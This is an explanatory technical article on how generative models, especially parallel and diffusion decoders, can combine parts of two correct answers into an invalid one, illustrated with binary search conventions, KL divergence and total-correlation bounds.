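# When generative models blend two correct answers into a wrong one

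## What it means to blend two correct answers

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, code, images or robot movements after training on many examples. Many problems given to these models have more than one correct answer. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and a theorem can have two very different proofs. Sometimes a model combines part of one correct answer with part of another, and the result is wrong. Such an output is a *blended answer*. Code is a good first example because anyone can run it and check the result.

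### Two correct programs and six broken ones

Binary search looks up a value in a sorted list. The program compares the target with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats on the other half until it finds the target or has nothing left to search. Two variables, `lo` and `hi`, mark the part of the list left to search. Here are two correct versions in Python.

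```python
def search_closed(A, t):        # hi is the last position in play
    lo, hi = 0, len(A) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = lo + (hi - lo) // 2
        if A[mid] == t: return mid
        if A[mid] < t:  lo = mid + 1
        else:           hi = mid - 1
    return -1                   # not found

def search_half_open(A, t):     # hi is one past the last position in play
    lo, hi = 0, len(A)
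    while lo < hi:
        mid = lo + (hi - lo) // 2
        if A[mid] == t: return mid
        if A[mid] < t:  lo = mid + 1
        else:           hi = mid
    return -1                   # not found
```

The versions differ in three lines: where `hi` starts, when the loop stops, and where `hi` moves after the middle element turns out too large. All three depend on what `hi` means. In the closed version, position `hi` is a candidate, so one element is left to check when `lo` equals `hi`. In the half-open version, none are left at that point because `hi` lies just past the last candidate. In *Binary Search Variants*, Dasdan (2026) sets these choices side by side, lists mixing them among the common pitfalls, and advises readers to "pick one convention and stick with it throughout."

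Three lines with two options each make eight programs. Two are the correct versions above, and the other six are mixtures. Every mixture fails on a list of one or two elements (n is the length of the list):

| `hi` starts at | Loop while | `hi` moves to | Failing input | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n − 1 | lo ≤ hi | mid | find 3 in [5] | Endless loop: `hi` stays at 0 |
| n − 1 | lo < hi | mid − 1 | find 5 in [5] | Missed element: the loop never runs |
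| n − 1 | lo < hi | mid | find 5 in [5] | Missed element: the loop never runs |
| n | lo ≤ hi | mid − 1 | find 7 in [5] | Read past the end, at position 1 |
| n | lo ≤ hi | mid | find 7 in [5] | Read past the end, at position 1 |
| n | lo < hi | mid − 1 | find 3 in [3, 5] | Missed element: `hi` jumps from 2 to 0 |

Dasdan also checked two of the six mixtures (the first and fifth in the table) with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that code is correct for all inputs. The verifier rejected both mixtures and accepted both pure versions. A mixture can still pass casual testing. For example, the one in the third row finds 1, 3 and 5 in the list [1, 3, 5, 7] but misses 7.

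Suppose a model learns from a large collection of binary searches, half of them closed and half of them half-open. Each convention is then a *mode*, one of several separate clusters of likely outputs. The programs within a cluster share the same three lines but differ in names and comments. The *joint distribution* gives the probabilities of whole programs, which here are one half for each convention and zero for each mixture. A *marginal* gives the probabilities for one line regardless of the others. Here every marginal is an even split, which doesn't show which lines belong together. A generator that picked each line separately at these odds would write a broken program more often than a working one.

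Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, put the same idea in a formula. For a problem $x$, first draw a strategy $z$ with probability $\pi_z(x)$, then draw the complete answer $y$ from that strategy's own distribution:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_z(x)\, p_z(y \mid x)$$

The draw of $z$ happens once per answer. In these terms, a blend is an answer whose parts come from different values of $z$.

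### How models produce text

Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An *autoregressive model* writes one token at a time, each in view of all the earlier ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, say 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The program draws one token at those odds, a step known as *sampling*, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With "all" in place, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step, a rule that *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states for texts of any length. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ it reads

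$$p(a, b, c) = p(a)\, p(b \mid a)\, p(c \mid a, b)$$

where the last factor is the probability of $c$ once $a$ and $b$ are in place. In the search example, then, the line that set `hi` is already part of the model's input when it comes to write the line that moves `hi`. Most language models in use today work this way.

*Parallel decoding* chooses several tokens in the same step. The text models that do this are mostly *diffusion language models*, which start from masked or noisy text and fill in many positions over a few steps. In masked models, each run of the network produces a separate probability distribution for every blank. The program selects some of the blanks, fills each from its own distribution, and runs the network again. Filling ten blanks together takes one run instead of ten. *PIG* (2026), a paper on speeding up such models, sets out this reduction formally. But tokens filled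 in the same step do not depend on one another, because each is drawn from its own marginal distribution rather than from the joint distribution of all of them. Where a text could name New York or Mexico City, the model may write "New City", an example from *Understanding the ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025).

Gu, Bradbury and colleagues ran into this problem before diffusion models for text existed, when they built a translator that produced all its words at once (*Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, 2017). "Thank you" can be translated into German as "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank", but a system that picks each word independently and can produce both can also produce "Danke Dank". They compared such a system to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the others chose.

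Parallel decoders are now commercial products. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) lists releases from Inception, Google and NVIDIA, and warns that tokens chosen in the same step can clash, as in "she sell". These systems write an answer over several steps. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) reports that Google's DiffusionGemma settles roughly 13 to 26 tokens at a time. Each batch depends on the batches before it, so tokens are independent only within a batch. Some diffusion models can also replace a token they have already written, which an ordinary autoregressive model cannot do.

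Both kinds of model usually learn by *likelihood training*, which adjusts the model to give the training examples as much probability as possible. Jurafsky and Martin describe the procedure for an autoregressive model. At each position, the model receives the true text so far and predicts the next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of about 0.82 and a probability of 1 gives zero. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average penalty. If half the examples continue one way and half the other, the average is lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability of one half. The penalty doesn't measure whether a program runs. A mixture raises it only indirectly, because probability given to the mixture is not available for the real examples.

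*Temperature* is a setting applied afterwards, when the model writes. The network first produces a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the program divides the scores by the temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as the model learned them. In the textbook's example, which has only four candidate tokens, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the leading token's probability from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, all four are nearly equally likely. Near zero, sampling becomes *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token. Lowering the temperature strengthens an existing preference, but two lines with equal scores stay equally likely at any temperature.

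### A three-part test

It is tempting to call any muddled output a blend. A stricter use of the word requires three things:

1. Each part of the output fits some correct answer.
2. No single correct answer contains all the parts.
3. The model can produce each of those correct answers separately.

The first condition separates blends from plain mistakes. A well-known bug in binary search comes from computing the midpoint as `(lo + hi) / 2`. In languages with fixed-size integers, the sum can overflow on very long lists. According to Dasdan, Java's standard library had this bug for nine years. In those languages, no version that is correct for every list contains this line, so the error is not a blend.

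The parts have to be the choices in which the correct answers differ, like the three lines above. If the parts were single tokens, almost every error would meet the first condition, since almost every token occurs in some correct program. The second condition requires knowing all the correct answers, or at least being able to show that a given combination fails. This is feasible for short programs and puzzles but usually not for essays or business plans, so claims about blending in such material are weaker.

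The third condition excludes errors caused by ignorance. If a model has learned only the closed version and gets a line wrong, it has not mixed in anything else. One way to check that a model knows both answers is to sample it repeatedly. Li and colleagues trained a model on problems that each came with two worked solutions, one breadth-first (explore all nearby options before going deeper) and one depth-first (follow one option to its end before backing up). They then sampled eight answers to each of 200 new problems. The model gave at least one fully correct answer of each kind on 189 of the problems, while models trained on only one strategy did so on none.

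Repeated sampling can miss an answer that a model could give but rarely does. To address this, Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, took puzzles with up to six valid solutions and added cues, which were facts that ruled out all but one solution. When a puzzle had six solutions, three models gave the least frequent one in only 4 to 10% of attempts without a cue, but in 95 to 100% of attempts with a cue. Hou and Tang point out that a cue also makes the puzzle easier. Success with a cue also doesn't show that the model considered that solution when it answered without one.

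An output can pass all three parts of the test even if the model didn't combine the two answers itself. For example, people often make mistakes when they write binary search. In classes that the programmer Jon Bentley taught at IBM and Bell Labs, about 90% of professionals still had bugs after half an hour of work, and a 1988 study found correct code in only 5 of 20 textbooks. Dasdan cites both figures. A model trained on human code has probably seen some of the six mixtures and may be repeating one. The test classifies errors only by their form, so to show that a model combined two answers itself, a researcher also has to control its training data.

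### What a blend is not

*Mode collapse* is close to the opposite failure. A collapsed model produces mostly one mode and rarely the others, but its answers can still be correct. Hou and Tang found this in all six models they tested. On puzzles with six solutions, a model's most common solution made up a share of its valid answers 28 to 47 percentage points above what an even spread would give. Their measure of variety counts only valid answers. A blended answer would be counted as invalid, together with replies that broke off early, so a study of diversity can seem thorough without providing any information about blending.

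A blend is an inconsistency within one output, so disagreement between repeated samples is not blending. If someone asks for a binary search ten times and gets five versions with closed intervals and five with half-open ones, all ten programs work. Li and colleagues saw such disagreement without blending. Their model used both strategies across samples, but it never changed strategy within a sample before its first error.

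Some combinations are deliberate and work. In 1962 Hermann Bottenbruch published a binary search that starts `hi` at n − 1, loops while `lo` is below `hi`, and moves `hi` to mid − 1. The version in the second row of the table does the same and fails even on a one-element list. Bottenbruch's program works because, unlike that version, it rounds the midpoint up, moves `lo` to mid instead of mid + 1, and checks for equality once, after the loop ends. Dasdan verified Bottenbruch's program, then changed only the rounding, and the verifier rejected the result. Borrowing from two methods is therefore not an error in itself, and a detector that flagged every mixed program would flag Bottenbruch's.

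The first open question is what causes blends. One possible cause is that a model writing several tokens in the same step chooses each independently of the others. This cannot explain a blend from a model that writes one token at a time, where the cause would have to lie in training, sampling or the data. A second question is how blends differ from *hallucination*, fluent output that is false or unsupported. The two overlap, but in a biography that merges two people of the same name, every sentence can be true of one of them, so checking it sentence by sentence may find no errors. It is therefore uncertain whether a blend can be detected without already knowing the correct answers. It is also unclear whether further training removes blends or only teaches a model to keep to one answer and drop the rest.

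## Theory: which training objectives and output forms produce averages

A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side shows how training alone can produce a blend. Suppose half the demonstrations pass one metre to the left and half pass one metre to the right. Write the sideways position as $t = -1$ or $t = +1$. A network learns to output a single number $f$, and the penalty on each example is the squared difference between $f$ and $t$. The average penalty is

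$$\tfrac{1}{2}(f+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f-1)^2 = f^2 + 1$$

The average penalty is lowest, at 1, when $f = 0$, which steers the robot into the obstacle. A network that always went right would never crash, but its average penalty would be 2.

### Why squared error gives the mean

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derives the general result. Let $m$ be the mean of the target values that occur with an input $x$. Write $f - t$ as $(f - m) + (m - t)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because $m - t$ does, and what remains is

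$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-t)^2 \mid x\big] = (f-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t \mid x)$$

The network cannot change the second term, the spread of the targets. The first term is zero when the output equals the mean, so more data or a larger network brings the output closer to the mean, whether or not the mean is a valid answer. If 70% of the demonstrations went right, the output would be 0.4, which is still not a route anyone took.

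The same arithmetic affects evaluation. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) studies problems in which a program must infer a hidden quantity from a measurement that several values fit. If the valid values form two well-separated clusters at $-a$ and $+a$, the prediction 0 gets the best squared-error score, even though values near 0 have almost no probability. A benchmark that scores robots by squared error would therefore rank the average of two valid actions first, even when that average causes a crash.

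Squared error is also a special case of likelihood training. Suppose a model describes the target with one bell curve (a *Gaussian*) of fixed width $\sigma$, centred on the network's output. The negative logarithm of the probability density it gives to a target is then $(f-t)^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so the most likely centre is the one with the least squared error. Bishop kept the likelihood and changed the curve. His network outputs the ingredients of a weighted sum of several Gaussians:

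$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, \phi_i(t \mid x)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th Gaussian $\phi_i$. For the robot, two Gaussians are enough, and the network outputs six numbers (two weights, two centres and two widths) instead of one. Likelihood training can place one curve on each side of the obstacle, so a command sampled from the model steers the robot left or right. The robot crashes again only if someone uses the mean of the two curves as the command.

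### Forward and reverse KL

The robot example mixes up two possible causes: the objective and the shape of the model's output. To separate them, we need a measure of mismatch between the data distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

$$\text{forward: } D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad \text{reverse: } D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

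For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. Forward KL is large when the model gives little probability to something in the data, and reverse KL is large when the model produces something that the data rarely contain. Likelihood training minimises forward KL because forward KL equals the training penalty, which is the average of $-\log q(y)$ over the data, plus a term that depends only on the data.

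Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, call the fitting of a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians the canonical example of the difference. Let half the data lie around −1 and half around +1, each half a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. The model is one Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. Under forward KL, training has to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[(y-\mu)^2]}{2s^2}$$

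The best $\mu$ is the mean of the data, 0. The best $s^2$ is the variance of the data, which is $1^2$ for the distance of the modes from the centre plus $0.1^2$ for the width of each mode, 1.01 in total. Here is how that fit compares with a Gaussian that matches the right-hand mode and ignores the other one:

| Model | Forward KL (bits) | Reverse KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1.01 | 2.3 | 26 |
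| Mean +1, variance 0.01 | 143 | 1.0 |

Forward KL is much lower for the wide curve, because the narrow one gives almost no probability to half the data. But about seven in ten samples from the wide curve lie more than three standard deviations from the nearest mode. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow curve, whose samples all look like real data. The narrow curve could equally have settled at −1. When the modes have equal weights, the starting point of training determines which one it fits.

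When the modes have unequal weights, minimizing reverse KL usually favors the heavier one. *CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fast video generation, works out the case where the modes don't overlap. A model that reproduces one mode of weight $\pi$ exactly and drops the others has a reverse KL of $-\log \pi$. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, that is 0.5 bits for the heavier mode and 1.7 for the lighter. The lighter mode can still give the lower total if the model fits it much better, since any error in the fit adds to the reverse KL. Dropping the other mode adds no further penalty, so reverse KL avoids the blend here but leads to mode collapse.

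A model doesn't average two modes if it can represent both. For example, a mixture of two Gaussians can fit a two-Gaussian target exactly, and forward and reverse KL are both zero at that fit. Zucchet and Linderman prove that the two objectives also push a model in nearly the same direction once it is close to its target. The choice between them matters only when a model can't match the target or starts far from it, which is why it comes up in *distillation*, the training of one model to imitate another. Likelihood training therefore produces averages only when the family of distributions the model can represent is too simple for the data.

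### From numbers to tokens

A program cannot contain the average of `lo <= hi` and `lo < hi`. Bishop notes that when the targets are categories, each coded as a list of zeros with a single one, the conditional average is the probability of each category. Sampling from these probabilities always picks a valid loop test, so blending is not a problem for a single discrete choice.

A model that chooses two words in the same step can combine parts of two correct answers into a wrong one. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two blanks should read "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. A parallel decoder that can produce both cities must give some probability to each of the four words. The probability of each pair is the product of its two words' probabilities, so "New Angeles" and "Los York" also have positive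 probability, however much the model is trained.

Likelihood training gives each word a probability of one half, because that maximizes the likelihood of the two real cities, and half of all outputs are then mixtures. A decoder that always wrote "New York" would never produce a mixture, but it would give zero probability to half the data, so its forward KL would be infinite. The restriction to independent word choices leads to the error here, as the restriction to a single Gaussian did in the robot example.

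### A floor for writing everything in one step

The size of the loss has an exact expression in terms of *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

A fair choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair choice among eight has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. *Conditional total correlation* is the sum of the entropies of the separate parts minus the entropy of the whole, once the prompt $X$ is known:

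$$C(Y \mid X) = \sum_i H(y_i \mid X) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$C$ is zero when the parts are independent and grows as they become more dependent on each other. For the two cities, each word has 1 bit of entropy and the pair also has 1 bit, so $C = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers*, proved that a model which writes all its tokens independently in one step has a forward KL of at least $C$. The proof is short. Since the model's probability for a whole text is a product, the logarithm turns it into a sum:

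$$D(p \,\|\, q) = -H(Y \mid X) + \sum_i \mathbb{E}_p\big[-\log_2 q(y_i \mid X)\big]$$

Each term in the sum is the average penalty on one token. By Gibbs' inequality, this penalty is at least the token's entropy $H(y_i \mid X)$, and it equals that entropy only if the model predicts the token's marginal exactly. Replacing every term with its minimum gives $C$.

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an exact version of the bound. The total error is $C$ plus the sum of the model's errors on the individual marginals. Training can reduce the marginal errors to zero but cannot change $C$, which depends only on the data.

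The binary search from the previous section has three linked lines and an even split between the closed and half-open conventions. Each line has 1 bit of entropy, for a total of 3 bits, but the whole program has only 1 bit because there are only two programs. The difference of 2 bits is lost. A perfectly trained one-step decoder would write each of the eight combinations of lines one time in eight. Two of them work, so only one output in four would be coherent.

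Sorting all outputs into two groups, those that occur in the data and those that don't, can't increase the forward KL. For a decoder with perfect marginals, it follows that the share of outputs that occur in the data is at least $2^{-C}$. In the binary search, $C$ is 2 bits and the bound is exact, so one in four outputs occurs in the data. A low $C$ guarantees that impossible combinations are rare. At 0.1 bits, for example, at least 93% of outputs occur in the data.

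But $C$ doesn't measure how bad the remaining outputs are. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, using artificial strings whose exact distribution they knew. In every block of eight bits, one bit recorded whether the other seven contained an odd number of ones, with a small chance of error. When they made errors almost impossible in the data, nearly half the blocks from a parallel decoder with perfect marginals still broke the rule. As errors became rarer in the data, reverse KL rose above 100 bits, while forward KL stayed at roughly 16 to 19 bits. Readers therefore can't tell unusual output from impossible output in a study that reports only forward KL or only likelihood.

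One could also keep the parallel decoder and reject its bad drafts. The same paper proves that any accept-or-reject procedure that reproduces the true distribution exactly needs at least $2^C$ drafts on average, where $C$ is the total correlation in bits. This minimum is four for the binary search, as expected if one draft in four works, and 1,024 for a block with 10 bits of total correlation.

The output form sets the floor, so a richer form can go below it. A model could first sample the convention and then fill in all three lines at once from that convention's marginals. The result would be exact, for the same reason that two Gaussians are enough for the robot. The hard part is finding a hidden variable that separates the modes. Gu and colleagues had their translator first sample, for each English word, the number of German words it should produce. "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" have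 the same numbers, so this variable doesn't separate them.

### Spreading the choices over several steps

Diffusion language models normally write in several steps. Kang and colleagues extended the floor to this case. Let a decoder write the batches $S_1, S_2, \ldots, S_T$ in turn, each in view of all the earlier ones. Its forward KL is at least

$$\mathcal{L}_T = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\,C(S_i \mid X, S_{<i})\,\big]$$

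where $S_{<i}$ stands for everything written before step $i$. To prove this, write the probability of the whole text as a product over the batches. The total KL then becomes a sum with one term per batch, and the one-step result applies to each term. With a single batch, the formula gives back $C(Y \mid X)$. With one token per batch it gives zero, because a single token has no other token in its batch to clash with.

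In the binary search, the starting value of `hi` determines the convention, and therefore the other two lines. A decoder that writes the `hi` line first can fill in both remaining lines in the same step without loss, so it takes two steps instead of three. If the decoder fills in two of the lines first and the third afterwards, it also takes two steps, but it loses 1 bit in the first step, and half its programs are already broken before it writes the third line.

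Kang and colleagues also prove that the lowest possible floor never rises when the decoder gets an extra step. If one batch in the best division into $T$ batches is split into $A$ and then $B$, knowing $A$ can only lower the average uncertainty of the tokens in $B$ or leave it unchanged. The result applies to the best division at each number of steps. In the binary search example, a poor division into two steps can lose something that a good one does not.

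How fast the floor falls depends on the task, and it has little to do with how difficult the task seems. Kang and colleagues calculated $C$ for simple operations on a list of $n$ names:

- **Replace the name at a given position.** Every output token follows from the prompt, so $C = 0$ and one step is enough.
- **Replace one name at random.** Exactly one position must change, which links all of them. $C$ is $(n-1)\log_2\frac{n}{n-1}$. It approaches 1.44 bits for long lists, and a one-step sampler then succeeds about 37% of the time.
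- **Shuffle the list.** No name may appear twice. $C$ is $n\log_2 n - \log_2 n!$, which grows without limit. For four names it is 3.4 bits, and a one-step decoder succeeds 9% of the time. With two names per step, success rises to 37.5%, but it still falls towards zero as the list gets longer.

These figures assume a perfect model. Kang and colleagues' measurements on trained models follow the same pattern.

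### Taking the likeliest token

Random sampling can mix tokens from different answers because the decoder samples each position separately. Greedy decoding prevents this if one answer has more than half of the total probability. Each token of that answer then has a marginal probability above one half, so greedy decoding picks it. With a 60/40 split between the two binary searches, greedy decoding writes the more common one every time.

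With three answers this can fail. Suppose the correct answers are the pairs $(a, x)$, $(b, y)$ and $(c, y)$:

| Answer | Probability | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a, x)$ | 0.4 | $a$ | $x$ |
| $(b, y)$ | 0.3 | $b$ | $y$ |
| $(c, y)$ | 0.3 | $c$ | $y$ |

The most likely first token is $a$, at 0.4. The most likely second token is $y$, at 0.6, because two answers share it. Greedy parallel decoding therefore produces $(a, y)$, which is not a correct answer. Independent sampling would produce a correct pair 52% of the time ($0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.6$). An autoregressive model that picked the most likely token at each step would produce $a$ and then $x$, which is a correct answer.

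High confidence at each position doesn't guarantee a correct output either. When the task is to replace one random name in a list of ten, each position keeps its original name with a probability of 0.9, so one-step greedy decoding keeps all ten. Kang and colleagues point out that it fails at this task every time, whereas sampling sometimes succeeds.

*Fast-dLLM++* (Kasa, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives how much confidence is enough to guarantee that choosing the likeliest token at each position gives the most likely whole answer. Let $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ be the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at $n$ positions, and let $c_{\min}$ be the smallest. The chance that at least one of these tokens is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, so the greedy combination, which uses all of them, has a joint probability of at least $\sum_i c_i - (n-1)$. Any other combination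 has a probability of at most $1 - c_{\min}$. If the first bound is larger than the second, the greedy combination is the single most likely answer, however the positions depend on each other.

When all the confidences are equal, the condition becomes

$$c > 1 - \frac{1}{n+1}$$

This requires confidence above 0.67 for two tokens, 0.75 for three and 0.91 for ten. The list of ten names, at 0.9, falls just short. The three-answer example falls far short, since its confidences of 0.6 and 0.4 guarantee nothing about the pair. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a decoder that uses it will often write fewer tokens at once than it safely could. The condition also assumes that the model's confidences are accurate.

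A decoder that uses only marginals can't do much better, because very different joint distributions can have the same marginals. Asadov and colleagues compare four independent fair coins with four coins that must show exactly two heads. Each coin is fair in both cases, but $C$ is zero in the first and 1.4 bits in the second. Independent tosses satisfy the two-heads rule only 6 times in 16.

### How linked are the parts of real text?

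The proofs establish a minimum error that better training can't reduce for models of the same form. How large it is in practice depends on how strongly the parts of real answers are linked, which is hard to measure because nobody knows the true distribution of English or Python. Huang and colleagues used trained models to estimate $C$ at 2.50 bits for an English–German translation benchmark and 2.20 bits for an English–Romanian one. On both, the one-step translator scored far below an autoregressive one. The two scored almost the same on an artificial dataset where $C$ was 0.92 bits.

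Asadov and colleagues measured the dependency $C$ in four current diffusion models from two open families, Dream-Coder and LLaDA. They hid blocks of four adjacent tokens in Wikipedia articles and Python problems. One run of the network gives the four marginal entropies. For the joint entropy, they revealed the tokens one at a time in random order, added up the uncertainty at each step, and averaged over 64 orders. With text on both sides of the gap, $C$ averaged about 1.7 bits on three of the models. When everything after the gap was hidden too, as when a model continues a prompt, $C$ averaged around 5 bits. The fourth model, an instruction-tuned version of Dream-Coder, gave unreliable estimates on prose because its predictions in different orders were inconsistent.

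So real text is far from independent, but less tightly linked than the binary search. $C$ can be at most the sum of the marginal entropies minus the largest of them. The three lines of the binary search reach their maximum of 2 bits, while blocks of real text typically reached about half of theirs.

These figures don't measure how often models blend answers, because total correlation counts every kind of dependency, including the grammar and spelling within a single strategy. Some mixtures are also harmless. If half of all writers use "colour" and "grey" and the other half "color" and "gray", choosing the words independently loses 1 bit, but "colour" next to "gray" doesn't mislead readers. The researchers also chose the blocks themselves, whereas a decoder picks its own positions and may avoid the worst combinations. In the binary search, the line that sets `hi` and the loop test are next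 to each other, so a decoder that fills in twenty tokens at a time could well fill in both together. The line that moves `hi` comes several lines later and may be filled in at a different step, when the first two lines either already conflict or have settled which version it should follow.

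## Theory: why writing one token at a time should prevent blends, and how it can still fail

An autoregressive model that has learned its training distribution exactly never blends two strategies if no training answer does. The minimum forward KL falls to zero when a decoder writes one token per step, so the form of the output doesn't prevent the model from matching the data. The model doesn't need a label for the strategy, because the text it has already written contains that information.

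### How the first lines settle the later ones

The mixture formula, with its strategy probabilities $\pi_z(x)$ and text distributions $p_z$, also gives the probability that an answer begins with the tokens $y_{<t}$. Dividing the probability of that opening plus one more token by the probability of the opening alone gives the distribution of the next token:

$$p^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\sum_z \pi_z(x)\, p_z(y_{<t} \mid x)\, p_z(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_j \pi_j(x)\, p_j(y_{<t} \mid x)} = \sum_z w_z\, p_z(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

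$$w_z = \frac{\pi_z(x)\, p_z(y_{<t} \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi_j(x)\, p_j(y_{<t} \mid x)}$$

The next token comes from a weighted mix of the strategies. The weight $w_z$ is the *prefix posterior*, the probability of strategy $z$ given what the model has written so far. Each new token multiplies the odds between two strategies by the ratio of the probabilities they give to that token.

In the binary search example, suppose that 60% of closed programs but only 20% of half-open ones name the function `bsearch`. Writing that name triples the odds in favour of the closed version. The line `hi = len(A) - 1` then rules out the half-open version, because no half-open program contains it.

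| Last thing written | Weight of closed | Weight of half-open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| `def bsearch(A, t):` | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| `hi = len(A) - 1` | 1 | 0 |

After that, the model writes `lo <= hi` and `hi = mid - 1` with certainty. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a whole program cancels every denominator except the first, which is 1, and gives $p^*(y \mid x)$. A mixed program has probability zero under both strategies, so the model also gives it probability zero.

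Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that every distribution over sequences has a next-token predictor that reproduces it. That predictor also has the lowest training penalty, as noted for the mixture of strategies by Li and colleagues, whose graph-search models did keep to one strategy. Likelihood training alone is therefore not enough to cause blends in a model of this kind. This argument only works if the model fits the data exactly and the sampler leaves its probabilities unchanged, and neither is true in practice.

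### Small leaks over many steps

The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token at least a little, so the wrong strategy's tokens never reach exactly zero. Suppose an answer has 50 steps at which the strategy already in use requires one token and the other strategy requires a different one. At each of these steps the model gives 99% to the token that fits and 1% to the other. If nothing repairs a slip, the share of blended outputs is

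$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{50} \approx 0.39$$

The binary search has only two such steps after the line that sets `hi`, so the same leak would spoil about 2% of programs. To keep blends below 5% over 50 steps, the leak must be about 0.1% or less.

Temperature has a large effect on this figure. At temperature $\tau$, a leak of $\epsilon$ becomes

$$\epsilon_\tau = \frac{\epsilon^{1/\tau}}{\epsilon^{1/\tau} + (1-\epsilon)^{1/\tau}}$$

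| Temperature | Leak per step | Blended outputs after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 90% |

A lower temperature helps here because the model already prefers the right token at every step.

Bachmann and Nagarajan give the same formula for errors of any kind and call the effect snowballing. An error rate of 1% per token spoils 86.6% of 200-token answers. They point out that snowballing is a failure to carry out a plan, and that the model may still have learned a good one. A program that checks the output and backs up after a mistake could recover the right answer.

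The calculation also assumes the same leak at every step, which is unlikely. If the line that settled the strategy is far back in the text and the network fails to use it, the weights move back towards their starting values and the leak can approach 50%. A model that used none of the earlier lines of the binary search would write a mixture three times in four, as the one-step parallel decoder does.

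*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how large the leaks are in trained models. The Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, were trained on public data, so Izzo could count which tokens followed a given piece of text and compare the counts with the models' probabilities. Izzo measured the difference by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. For the best-fitting fifth of the sampled texts, the distance was at most 0.0056. Most of the closest matches were templates and standard bits of code with one possible continuation, so they resemble steps where the strategy is already settled.

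Blending is still possible even with this close fit. If a 0.56% error at each step went entirely to the other strategy's token, about a quarter of 50-step outputs would be blends. Izzo's distances don't show where the misplaced probability goes, so the true figure could be far lower.

### What sampling settings do to whole texts

Most programs that sample from a language model also discard unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens at each step. *Nucleus* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities total at least a chosen amount, such as 0.9. In both cases, the program then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Because it does this separately at each step, it changes the relative probabilities of whole texts.

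For example, let a model start with $a$ (0.55) or $b$ (0.45). After $a$, the likeliest tokens are $x$ (0.5) and $y$ (0.4). After $b$, they are $u$ (0.5) and $v$ (0.1), and many rare tokens share the remaining 0.4. Top-k sampling with $k = 2$ reverses the order of the two likeliest texts:

| Text | Original model | Rescaled at each step | Rescaled once, over whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ax$ | 0.275 | 0.306 | 0.359 |
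| $bu$ | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.294 |

After $b$, the sampler removes tokens holding 40% of the probability and redistributes that share to the two tokens it keeps, so $bu$ gains more than $ax$. Rescaling once over all the remaining texts would keep their original proportions. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* that, in the worst case, the KL divergence between the two methods grows in proportion to the maximum text length.

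This distortion cannot make an exact model blend, because rescaling leaves a probability of zero at zero. It changes how often each strategy and each wording appears. In a leaky model, discarding tokens usually reduces blending. If the right token has 99% and the other strategy's token has 1%, nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps only the right token and removes the leak, while top-k with $k = 2$ keeps both and changes nothing. Discarding tokens can also increase a leak slightly. If the right token has 80%, the other strategy's token has 10%, and various harmless tokens share the rest, top-k with $k = 2$ raises the leak from 10% to about 11%.

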